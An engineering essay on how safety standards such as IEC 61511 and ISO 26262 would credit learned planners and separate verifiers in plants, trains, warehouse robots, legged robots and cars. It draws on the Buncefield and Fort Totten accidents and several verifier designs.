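IEC 61511 is the process-plant counterpart of the general standard IEC 61508. Both grade a safety function by its *safety integrity level* (SIL). IEC (2003) defined the levels in the first edition of IEC 61511 as follows, with each band including its stricter end:

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in continuous use |
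|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

In the worked example, the trip system needs the very top of SIL 3 if it works alone and the top of SIL 1 if the relief valve gets full credit. A slightly stricter target would push the lone trip system into SIL 4. At the highest levels, the process industry's standard tends to favour layered designs. IEC tells designers to avoid SIL 4 functions where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain over a system's life. It asks them to consider a safer process or extra layers instead, and notes that a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system can together meet a SIL 3 requirement.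 ISO 26262, the automotive standard, has its own rules for dividing a requirement.

A SIL can also overstate a system's reliability. Bridges and colleagues object that the standards base it on the instruments alone and leave out human errors, such as forgetting to switch a system back on after maintenance or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. They argue that including these errors can lower a SIL 3 function to SIL 1.

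The plant's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, flows and levels where the operators want them. Nobody has to build it to the safety standard, so IEC limits what an analyst may claim for it:

- **As a cause of accidents:** the analyst may not assume that it fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years.
- **As a protection layer:** it may reduce risk by a factor of 10 at most. The 2003 edition required a factor below 10, and the second edition, which IEC (2026) still lists as current, allows exactly 10.
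- **In several roles:** no more than two items in one scenario may go through it, counting the initiating event.

The first two limits fall where SIL 1 begins. A better figure is safety-system performance, so anyone who claims it must design and maintain the control system as a safety system. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, describes how assuming too low a failure rate for an ordinary control loop amounts to treating it as a SIL 1 safety controller. IEC also advises caution about credit because part of the control system may have started the event. If a failed flow sensor caused the problem, the analyst cannot expect it to recover in time to help solve it.

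Ed Marszal of Kenexis, a long-standing member of the American committee that works on the standard, illustrates the third limit with a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the control system lets the flow drop, the tubes can overheat and burst. The same control system might raise an alarm for the operator and turn the flame down to its minimum. The control system's failure, the alarm and the low flame make three items in one scenario, so analysts can credit either the alarm or the low flame, but not both. The committee thought allowing only one item would be too restrictive, so it knowingly accepted some dependence between layers.

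### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. A gauge showed the petrol level in the control room and was set to trigger three alarms, each at a higher level than the last. Above these levels, a separate switch was meant to close the pipeline valves automatically and sound a final alarm.

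The gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning. Its reading stayed below all three alarm levels while the tank went on filling, so no alarm sounded. The switch did not work either, and at 5:37 petrol began to spill from the roof. The vapour formed a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 6:01. The fire that followed burned for five days. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the regulators of major-hazard sites, the explosion and fire injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

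All three alarms depended on one gauge and on the same supervisor to respond, so they were not independent. If an analyst had treated them as separate layers and given each a failure probability of 1 in 10, the calculated probability of all three failing would have been 1 in 1,000.

The switch failed for a different reason. Staff tested it by moving a lever, and afterwards had to padlock the lever in its working position. The contractor's staff thought the padlock only prevented tampering and left it off, so the lever could drop into a position that disabled the switch. This position was useful only on tanks where the switch had to detect a low level, so it had no purpose on Tank 912. The manufacturer later added a pin to block that position.

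The same people looked after the gauge and the switch, although the two had no faulty part in common. One contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. The operations manager did not know how often this happened. Another busy petrol tank had run for at least nine months without a high-level switch. Management never examined the gauge and the switch together. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable.

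The investigators concluded that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring, repeating a lesson from the inquiry into that year's explosion at the Texas City refinery. UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, records a recommendation that similar sites fit an automatic system physically and electrically separate from the gauge. This is sensible, but a separate switch does not help if the people who maintain it do not understand it. A task group had also proposed using LOPA to decide how reliable the new systems should be, but regulators who reviewed a sample of the resulting reliability assessments found fundamental errors.

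Plants still make the simpler mistake of connecting the protection system to the control system. *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes a petrol overfill in which the protection depended on the control system and failed along with it.

### How much credit a learned planner could earn

A learned planner has much the same role in a machine as the ordinary control system has in a plant. It runs the machine in normal operation, its developers have not built it to a safety standard, and its mistakes create the demands the verifier has to meet. The IEC wrote its limits for process plants, so applying them to a car or robot is only an analogy, but it gives a rough idea of how much credit would be reasonable.

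If a scenario begins with a hazardous plan from the planner, the analyst cannot give the planner credit for stopping it. The analyst can only give it credit for producing such plans rarely, and may not assume a rate below one per 100,000 hours. To support even that rate with 95% confidence from operation alone, developers would need about 300,000 hours without a hazardous plan.

If something else starts the scenario, such as another driver swerving into the lane, the planner could count as a layer and reduce the risk by a factor of up to 10. The verifier's requirement would then be one SIL lower. But the planner would still have to pass the four tests, and regression faults after retraining make the last two hard to pass.

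Analysts also have less basis for assigning a number to a planner than to a valve. The planner's mistakes are what IEC calls *systematic failures*, which have a cause such as a design error and persist until someone changes the design. IEC notes that analysts usually cannot quantify protection against these failures. A factor of 10 for a planner would therefore be a convention to limit optimism, and developers would still have to justify applying it to their planner.

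IEC is revising IEC 61508 to address artificial intelligence. Voting on the third edition's first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft sorts AI software into technology classes. In the text posted by BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to class I, and to class II only with the extra requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Developers would first have to determine which class their planner belongs to.

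### When the planner and verifier share sensors

Suppose that the planner and the verifier use the same camera, and that once in 10,000 hours it fails to show an obstacle. The planner then proposes to drive through the obstacle, and the verifier detects no problem. The verifier's probability of failure on demand is 1 in this case, regardless of its results in tests with a working camera. Unless another layer prevents it, the machine has an accident once in 10,000 hours. When the camera is working and the planner makes a mistake, the analysis can still give the verifier its usual credit.

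The analyst therefore has to treat the camera fault and the planning mistake as separate scenarios. IEC warns about the same problem in plants, where one fault in similar equipment can both create a demand for protection and disable that protection. It lets a control system use a safety system's devices if a failure of the control system cannot compromise the safety function. For a machine, this would permit the planner to read the verifier's camera through a connection that cannot disturb the camera, but a camera fault could still give both of them wrong data.

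An attacker can also be a shared cause of failure. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) extends the LOPA formula to include security failures of the control and safety systems.

### LOPA for autonomous machines

VTT reports that ISO 17757:2019, the standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, lists layer of protection analysis (LOPA) as a risk analysis method. VTT also recommends LOPA for judging whether autonomous machines in ports and other logistics sites have enough independent protection layers, but it does not include a worked example for a real machine.

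One difficulty is that machines need their protection much more often than plants do. VTT considers probability of failure on demand a suitable measure for events that happen about once a year or less, whereas two vehicles might meet at a junction every hour. Machinery engineers therefore usually measure dangerous failures per hour instead.

This affects how much a better planner reduces accidents. Suppose the verifier's brake connection fails silently once per 100,000 hours and technicians test it once a year. If the planner makes a hazardous plan every 1,000 hours of continuous operation, the chance is almost nine in ten that one will occur between the silent failure and the next test. Halving the planner's rate of hazardous plans would prevent only about an eighth of these accidents, but testing the connection every day would prevent nearly all of them. The planner's quality matters more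 when the verifier misreads a scene, because the accident-rate relation still holds in that case.

The other difficulty is that LOPA treats an accident as a chain of events that begins with a failure, but a machine can cause harm even when every part works as designed. VTT describes an alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation, such as braking that starts too late or stops too soon. STPA suits a learned planner better in this respect, but critics object that it is qualitative and does little to rank risks. VTT suggests the two can complement each other. A designer could use STPA to find the hazardous plans and LOPA to work out how reliably the verifier must stop them.

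## Automatic trains and warehouse robots: one safety system under an uncredited controller

Railways separated driving a train from keeping it safe long before anyone trained a neural network to drive. On Washington's Metrorail, designed in the early 1970s, one system drove the trains while separate equipment kept them from colliding. Similarly, in many warehouse robots, navigation software chooses the route and a laser scanner stops the robot if anything comes too close. Because the safety argument does not rely on the controller, it stays much the same whether the controller is a simple program, a person or a learned planner.

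### Train protection on Metrorail

Metrorail's *automatic train operation* started each train, held its speed and stopped it at the platform. *Automatic train protection* acted as the verifier, setting a speed limit for each train that fell to zero if the train had to stop to keep clear of another. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), train operation used the lowest of three speeds: the protection system's limit, a speed chosen to suit the timetable, and a braking profile for the next station. Equipment near the track generated the limit, and control centre staff could not change it.

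The protection system located trains with about 3,000 *track circuits*, electrically separate blocks of track between 12 and 477 metres long. A transmitter at one end of each block sent a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrived, it energised a relay, and the system counted the block as vacant. A train's wheels and axles diverted the signal before it reached the receiver, so the relay lost power and the system counted the block as occupied.

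This arrangement is safe against most faults. If a transmitter fails, the receiver gets no signal and the system treats an empty block as occupied, which delays trains but does not endanger them. A train that received no speed command for any reason also got a limit of 0 mph. Such equipment had to follow the design rule that no single failure should lead to an unsafe condition, rather than meet a permitted failure rate.

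The controller could change because the protection system enforced the same limits whichever one was in use. On the day of the 2009 accident, one of the two trains was under automatic control, while the other's operator was driving by hand, against the rules, because he preferred to choose where to stop at platforms. The NTSB found that the protection system enforced the same separation in either mode. The report also describes train operation as safety-critical, but trains relied on the protection system to keep them apart.

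### Fort Totten, 2009

On 17 June 2009, technicians finished replacing a part that fed the signal into the rails near Fort Totten station. To make the relay respond reliably with the new part, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, which was well within its specification. At that setting, an unwanted oscillation in the transmitter's amplifier became strong enough to travel through the metal equipment rack to the receiver, which accepted it as the signal from the rails. The relay then indicated a vacant block even when a train was there.

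The circuit missed almost every train for the next five days. An undetected train lost its speed commands and began to brake, but it could normally roll into the next block, where the system detected it again.

On 22 June, train 214 entered the faulty block at about 25 mph instead of the authorised 45 mph, because its operator was slowing for a train ahead. It stopped entirely inside the 225-metre block. The protection system had been holding train 112 behind it with a speed limit of 0 mph. At 4:57:20 p.m., no longer detecting train 214, the system raised that limit to 55 mph, and train 112 accelerated automatically. Its operator pressed the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train from her until it was too late to avoid a collision. The crash killed her and eight other people, and emergency services took 52 others to hospital.

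The fail-safe default, a limit of 0 mph, helped cause the accident. It was meant to make train 214 safe, but a stopped train is safe only if the system still detects it. The controller also contributed, although the design did not rely on it to keep trains apart. Faster trains had coasted over the fault, but train 214 was slower and stopped there. Changing a controller's driving style, even to a more cautious one, can therefore make a hidden fault in the protection system fatal.

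### Why nothing else stopped train 112

The operator of train 112 was a poor backup. She had regularly worked rush-hour trains that stopped and restarted because of traffic ahead, so a brief stop followed by a new speed command looked normal to her. The NTSB cites research showing that people often fail to notice when a very reliable automatic system goes wrong.

The control centre could not help either, because its screens used data from the same track circuits. Its software produced about 8,000 alarms a week about circuits that seemed to be wrongly occupied or wrongly vacant, and these alarms could clear themselves. If a train disappeared from the data for 30 seconds, the software deleted it from the screen without an alarm. The designers added this feature to remove "ghost" trains, which faulty circuits created more than 1,000 times a week. It made the display easier to use but also hid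 the one sign that a real train had vanished from the data.

Maintenance staff had the best chance of finding the fault. Two near-collisions close to Rosslyn station in 2005 had shown that a circuit could fail to detect a train, and the transit authority had responded with a better test. None of the technicians the investigators interviewed knew about it. If the crew had used it after the work at Fort Totten, they would have found the fault. Archived data later showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been failing in this way since at least 1988. A 1980 safety analysis meant to identify events that could cause collisions did not cover failures inside the track circuits.

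After the accident, technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found 82 in which the oscillation reached the receiver. In eight of these, about one in 185 of all the circuits tested, it was strong enough to need correction. Any of the eight could have caused the only system that kept trains apart to fail.

In July 2009, three weeks after the collision, the NTSB urgently recommended more redundancy. It asked the authority to check the track data in real time and raise an automatic alert when a train disappeared from the data. This check would rely on the same circuits but would use their history. The protection system used only the current state of each block, so it could not detect that a train had entered a block and never left it.

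An alert that went through a person might still have come too late. Train 112 got its new speed limit only 48 seconds before the crash cut power to the track. In that time, the person would have had to notice the alert, believe it and radio the operator. The NTSB's report also mentions independent backup track circuits and separate tracking of train positions as possible forms of redundancy. All of these measures would strengthen protection without giving train operation any credit for avoiding collisions, so a railway can add layers of protection and still keep its controller out of the safety argument.

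### Laser scanners on warehouse robots

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a plane, usually a little above the floor, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The designer defines a *protective field* around the robot's path. If anything enters this field, the scanner's safety output makes the robot brake, whatever the navigation software has commanded. The scanner does not have to distinguish a person from a box.

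The field must be longer than the robot's stopping distance. Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It covers 0.45 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, or 1.2 metres in all. At twice the speed it needs 3.9 metres. A robot that changes speed therefore needs fields of different sizes. The safety system must measure the speed itself, because if it relied on a figure from the navigation software, that software would become part of the trusted base. A heavy load that halves the braking rate lengthens the stopping distance at the lower speed from 1.2 to 1.95 metres. The designer can replace the navigation software freely but must check the fields again before raising the top speed or the payload.

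The main standard for these machines is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks and includes autonomous mobile robots among its examples (ISO, 2023). According to Process Online, a manufacturer assesses the hazards, chooses protective measures such as scanners, determines the minimum *performance level* for each safety function, and tests the result. The standard also sets requirements for the company that uses the robots, because the building is part of the system.

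Performance levels come from another standard, ISO 13849, and run from a, the least demanding, to e. Safety laser scanners are commonly rated for level d. Like SIL 2 in continuous use, this level allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. That limit covers equipment faults, but not cases where a working scanner cannot detect a person, such as someone leaning into the robot's path above the beam.

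Even a perfect scanner would fail the test of Koopman and colleagues, which assumes that the planner behaves as dangerously as possible. Such a planner could swing the back of the robot into someone standing outside the protective field, or turn so sharply that the load fell off. The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that a truck's control system has to control speed, stability, load and steering safely. A designer who gives the navigation software no safety credit must enforce limits on all four outside that software.

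### When one safety system can carry the claim

Trains and warehouse robots suit this design partly because engineers can list most of what might go wrong. A train moves along a fixed track, and its protection system guards against a short list of dangers: other trains, excessive speed, conflicting routes and doors that open at the wrong time. A warehouse robot has more freedom, but it works on a known floor at low speed, and its owner can control who enters the area. If a machine does varied work among the public, the list gets longer and the designer has less reason to believe it is complete.

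The sensing is also direct, since wheels divert a current and a body reflects a laser beam, so the verifier needs no learned model to interpret the scene. This removes the largest difficulty that Bloomfield and Rushby found with verifiers for cars, but ordinary engineering faults can still occur. The track circuit at Fort Totten measured the right quantity but failed to detect a train because its electronics malfunctioned.

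Stopping must also bring the machine to a safe state. It nearly always does for a warehouse robot on a level floor, but a stopped train is safe only while following trains can detect it. Some new robots cannot stand still without power.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

A two-legged robot stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance. If a safety system cuts power to those motors, as it might on a wheeled robot, the robot can fall on the person the system was meant to protect. A robot 1.7 metres tall could hit someone about that far away, and nobody can be sure which way it will fall.

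One solution is to keep people outside the area where the robot could fall. A scanner can then stop the robot early enough without any credit for the balance software, but people cannot work beside it. Another is a powered fallback in which the robot crouches or sits down before the motors switch off. This adds the battery, motors, balance sensors and balance software to the trusted base. If the robot learned to balance from data, the safety system then depends on a learned component, which the designer was trying to avoid. A wider base or wheels would avoid the problem, but the robot would lose some of the mobility that legs provide.

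Existing standards do not deal with this well. ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, according to BSI. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. BSI notes in its proposal for a new standard that companies already use such machines.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in 2028. The standard will apply only in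 workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover robots in homes. A second part, on integrating the robots into particular applications, will follow.

Another international standard for legged robots came out in 2026, but it concerns performance. According to 李 (*中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, 2026), it provides ways to test how well robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, perceive their surroundings and make decisions. A good result would be some evidence that a robot seldom falls during normal work, but would not show what happens after an emergency stop.

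China also plans mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports a consultation on these plans from 3 to 9 December 2026. Manufacturers cannot apply the standards until they are written. Deployment is moving faster. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a government programme that aims for regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies concentrated on physical safety, and fewer addressed standards.

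### Learned safety components in European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers warehouse robots and legged industrial robots but excludes trains and ordinary road vehicles. A designer choosing between a single safety system and a layered design mainly needs to know which components perform a *safety function*, which the regulation defines as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk.

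An outside body must assess products in six categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. These include components that have "self-evolving behaviour", use machine learning and ensure a safety function. If a learned system of this kind is built into a machine, the stricter procedure applies only to that system. Conventional devices that detect people are on a separate list, for which outside assessment is not always compulsory.

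This gives manufacturers a reason to prefer the sole-safety-system design. If a conventional scanner protects people and the planner gets no credit, the manufacturer can argue that the planner performs no safety function. In a layered design, the manufacturer claims that the planner reduces risk, which comes close to the regulation's definition. The planner could then need outside assessment, and presumably a further review after each retraining. A manufacturer might therefore avoid claiming credit for a planner even with good evidence that the planner made the machine safer.

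Even when the planner is uncredited, the regulation requires that the control system of an autonomous machine with self-evolving behaviour not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. The machine also may not change its own settings or rules while learning if the change could create a hazard. A conventional system that enforces a boundary on the machine's movements would be one way to meet part of these requirements.

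The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. The term might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also systems that developers train and then freeze, which is how most machine learning products work. On the narrower reading, a frozen network that detects people would fall outside the stricter category, although freezing it does not correct its mistakes. An official guide could help, and the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, had a subgroup working on AI in April. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission has since released some draft chapters, but not the complete guide.

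In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from direct application of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Until then, manufacturers may use standards developed for the AI Act, and the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements still apply.

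Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI-based emergency braking fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show the driver why. The Machinery Regulation only partly addresses this. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, it requires the software that performs safety functions to record data about its safety decisions, and manufacturers to ensure that the data are kept for a year. But the records exist solely to prove compliance to a national authority on request, so the regulation gives the driver no right to see them.

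A legged robot raises a further difficulty under the regulation, which requires that machines be stable enough not to fall and that a loss of power not create a hazard. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its motors, though it may keep the power on for operational reasons if it monitors and maintains the stopped condition. An emergency stop may also trigger protective movements. Crouching could fit these provisions. But a learned policy that controls the crouch performs a safety function, so the manufacturer must include it in the safety argument even if the robot also has a scanner.

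## ISO 26262: dividing a safety requirement between planner and verifier

The Machinery Regulation does not cover ordinary road vehicles. Carmakers instead follow ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508. ISO 26262 includes a procedure called *decomposition* for splitting one safety requirement between two components. A company that adds a verifier to check a learned planner can use decomposition to declare how much of the requirement each component is responsible for.

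### How analysts rate a hazard

Analysts combine a malfunction with a driving situation, such as steering too far on a two-way road, and rate the combination on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** is how often vehicles are in that situation, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
- **Controllability** is how well the driver or other people could still prevent the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

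A table converts the three ratings into an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A are rated QM, for "quality management", and need no special safety process. If none of the ratings is zero, adding the three numbers reproduces the table: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and any lower total gives QM. A hazard that could kill someone (S3) is therefore rated QM if the situation is very rare (E1) and drivers can normally control it (C2), because the total is 6.

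Becker, Yount and colleagues applied the method for the US road safety regulator in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018). In one case, a car on an undivided highway at 40 to 100 km/h steers too far and collides head-on with other traffic. They rated it S3 because people could die, and E4 because cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such conditions. They chose C3 because a driver who has handed over control may not take it back in time. The ratings add up to 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. They also used C3 for all cars that need no driver, since ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability when there may be nobody to steer.

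*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that, for software, an ASIL sets the degree of rigour that developers must apply. The safety integrity levels used in process plants instead correspond to failure rates. One of the standard's techniques for handling software errors is to run independent versions in parallel, which it recommends at ASIL C and highly recommends at ASIL D. The standard does not strictly require formal verification at any level, according to *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020). An ASIL D verifier may therefore lack the machine-checked proof that Littlewood and Rushby wanted for a "possibly perfect" channel.

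### The permitted splits

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the ways to divide a requirement. For ASIL D there are three:

- D(D) + QM(D)
- C(D) + A(D)
- B(D) + B(D)

The letter outside the brackets is the level to which engineers develop the component, and the letter inside is the level of the original requirement. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level. After the split, the original level still sets the targets for random hardware failures.

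In the standard's notation, the design with a single safety system is D(D) + QM(D), with the verifier at D and the planner at QM. The verifier carries the full requirement, and the planner gets no credit toward meeting it. B(D) + B(D) is a layered design in which the two share the requirement equally, and C(D) + A(D) is one in which they share it unequally.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) states that a requirement can be split between two components only if each could satisfy it alone and the two are sufficiently independent. This is stricter than layer counting in process plants, where engineers can multiply the contributions of several modest safeguards. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out that if the components are not independent enough, both inherit the original level. If a B(D) + B(D)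 split fails for this reason, the company must develop both components to ASIL D.

ISO 26262 lets two ASIL B components share an ASIL D requirement, but they may fail together more often than a single ASIL D component would fail. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still made the same mistakes. The case for B(D) + B(D) therefore depends heavily on the *analysis of dependent failures*, in which engineers look for causes that could make both components fail.

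### One hazard, divided both ways

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a parked van on a two-way street and has to cross the centre line to pass it. The car must never follow a path that conflicts with oncoming traffic, and analysts have rated this safety requirement ASIL D. If the car and an oncoming vehicle both travel at 50 km/h, the gap between them closes at about 28 metres per second, so a five-second pass needs about 140 metres of clear road.

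Applied to this requirement, the two splits demand roughly the following:

| | QM(D) planner + D(D) verifier | B(D) planner + B(D) verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Normal quality management. Its driving record does not count as safety evidence. | Must avoid oncoming traffic by itself. Developers need ASIL B evidence for this and must renew it after retraining. |
| Verifier | Must catch every conflicting path and start a safe response, to ASIL D. | Has the same task, to ASIL B. |
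| Sensors | Everything the verifier uses to find lanes and oncoming vehicles must support ASIL D. The planner's own sensors can be QM. | Each component needs its own sensing, to ASIL B. A sensor that both use must meet ASIL D. |
| Dependent failures | Engineers must show that the planner cannot disable, delay or mislead the verifier. | Engineers must also show that no shared cause, such as a wrong map, makes both accept the same bad path. |

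D(D) + QM(D) looks attractive because developers can retrain the planner freely. B(D) + B(D) requires them to develop a learned planner to ASIL B, and *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) observes that some of the standard's process requirements cannot apply to software based on machine learning.

But the verifier still has to determine whether 140 metres of road are clear, and detecting a motorcycle at that distance usually takes learned perception. With D(D) + QM(D), the company has moved the learned component from the planner into the verifier and raised that component's required level from B to D. The company could instead make the verifier forbid any crossing of the centre line, which requires only reliable knowledge of the car's position in its lane, but the car would then wait behind the van until the van left.

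### E-Gas: a monitor over engine software

Carmakers were already putting monitors over complex control software when they replaced the accelerator cable with a sensor and a computer. A software error could then make a car speed up by itself. A group of German manufacturers agreed on a common monitoring concept called E-Gas, short for "electronic gas pedal". The engineer nvdungx, in *EGAS Architecture Concept*, describes its three levels:

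1. **Function.** The main software controls the engine and checks its own sensors and outputs.
2. **Function monitoring.** Separate software compares the main software's inputs and outputs, and reacts if they do not fit together.
3. **Controller monitoring.** An independent hardware unit sends test questions to the processor that runs the main software. If the answers are wrong, it can shut off the outputs without the processor's help.

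The third level protects against a common-cause failure, because a faulty processor could disable both the engine software and the software that monitors it. The guidelines also call for simple monitoring functions and a test of the shut-off paths in every driving cycle, so that a broken shut-off is found soon.

E-Gas resembles a verifier over a planner, but engine control has an easier safe state. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) rates preventing unintended acceleration as ASIL B and preventing a loss of acceleration as only QM. When the monitor cuts engine power, it therefore replaces an ASIL B hazard with a QM one. The position of the driver's pedal also gives the monitor a good reference for what the engine should be doing. A planner's verifier has no such reference and must work out from the street whether a path is acceptable.

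Losing the planner is also much more serious than losing engine power. Becker and colleagues rated the unexpected loss of lane centring ASIL B with an attentive driver and ASIL D without one. A verifier that switches the planner off in response to a bad path could therefore replace one ASIL D hazard with another. nvdungx recommends E-Gas for systems up to ASIL B and notes that automated driving increasingly needs systems that keep operating after a failure.

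### Doers, checkers and the need for a second pair

Some engineers call the planner a *doer* and the verifier a *checker*. If the doer misbehaves, the basic version of this design shuts both down. Shutting down does not work for an aircraft in flight, or for a car in a fast lane or a tunnel, where stopping could be dangerous (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*).

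Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Carnegie Mellon University patent, add a second doer and checker for this reason. Their design works as follows:

1. The main planner proposes a path. Its checker traces the path across a grid map and rejects it if it crosses an occupied cell. The checker also enforces limits on acceleration, braking and steering that come from the second pair.
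2. Meanwhile, a backup planner prepares a path that brings the vehicle to a stop. A second checker tests this path, stores it, and tests it again at every time step in case the surroundings have changed.
3. A selector sends the main path to the vehicle's controls if the first checker has approved it. Otherwise it sends the backup path.
4. If neither path is available, or the backup has used up the time allowed for stopping, the selector triggers a last-resort stop. In a car, this means braking and cutting the throttle. An aircraft might deploy a parachute.

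The backup path has to end with the vehicle at rest. In the patent's example, a vehicle swerves around a tree and returns to its original speed, then encounters a boulder that was beyond sensor range when the swerve began.

Simplex, an older design, also switches from a complex controller to a simple one, but its simple controller must be highly dependable because nothing checks it. In the four-part design, both planners may fail in any way, even maliciously. The two checkers need high integrity, but they may fall silent when they fail because the selector treats silence as a rejection. Only the selector, the simplest component, must keep working when other parts fail. If the selector falls silent, the last-resort stop must trigger. In ISO 26262's notation, this amounts to two D(D) + QM(D) splits side by side.

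The checkers can be simple because each evaluates one path, while the planner has to search a huge number. However, Koopman and colleagues assume that the map contains every obstacle, so an error in the map can make both checkers fail. The parked-van case would also need a more complicated test than their basic example, because a grid of currently occupied cells does not show where an oncoming car will be in five seconds. Although the main planner gets no safety credit, its quality still affects whether anyone would want to use the vehicle, because a poor planner will make the vehicle keep switching to its backup and stopping.

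### The Munich online verifier

Moller, Neher and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a prototype verifier for the split in which only the verifier has an ASIL (*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, 2025). They ran the driving software on a powerful general-purpose computer and put the verifier on a separate processor with a real-time operating system, which keeps execution times predictable. This separation protects the verifier if the main computer crashes or is overloaded.

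The prototype tests whether a car could physically follow each proposed trajectory. It checks acceleration, the rate of turning, and curvature, which must satisfy

|curvature| ≤ tan(maximum steering angle) / wheelbase

For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a maximum steering angle of 35 degrees, the curvature limit is 0.25 per metre, or a circle with a radius of 4 metres. The verifier also scores each trajectory for comfort, speed and distance from a reference path, but it can use these scores only to rank trajectories that have passed the physical checks.

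Moller and colleagues added a time limit because a planner that stops sending valid trajectories is dangerous even if its last one was good. If no new trajectory arrives in time, the verifier issues a negative verdict. They cite 100 milliseconds as a benchmark for a self-driving car's maximum response time.

In 800 checks on the slower processor, the verifier took 1.1 milliseconds on average and never more than about 1.2. On a fast desktop computer it averaged 0.17 milliseconds but once needed 1.5. The slower processor is better for a safety argument because its worst case is shorter and its timing more consistent. Delays in passing messages between the two computers varied more, and the group still has to solve this.

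The tests showed that a small automotive processor can run these checks quickly enough, but not that the verifier prevents accidents. The verifier processed recorded trajectories instead of controlling a car. When the researchers inserted gaps between messages, it logged the violations but took no action because it had no fallback yet. It also did not check for collisions, so it would have accepted a smooth path into an oncoming lorry.

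Moller and colleagues plan to add simplified collision checks and a fallback planner. But the verifier would receive its list of surrounding vehicles from the main driving software. If that software missed the lorry, the planner would choose the oncoming lane and the verifier would approve it. Separate processors do not make the planner and verifier independent for this hazard. The decomposition rules would therefore require the shared object detection to meet ASIL D, and it may well be a learned component.

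### Hazards with nothing broken

Even a perfectly executed split leaves a gap, because ISO 26262 concerns faults. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), which contains the decomposition rules, covers hazards caused by malfunctions and excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it works as intended. A learned planner with no fault in its processor, code or sensors can still steer into the oncoming lane because road works have left confusing markings.

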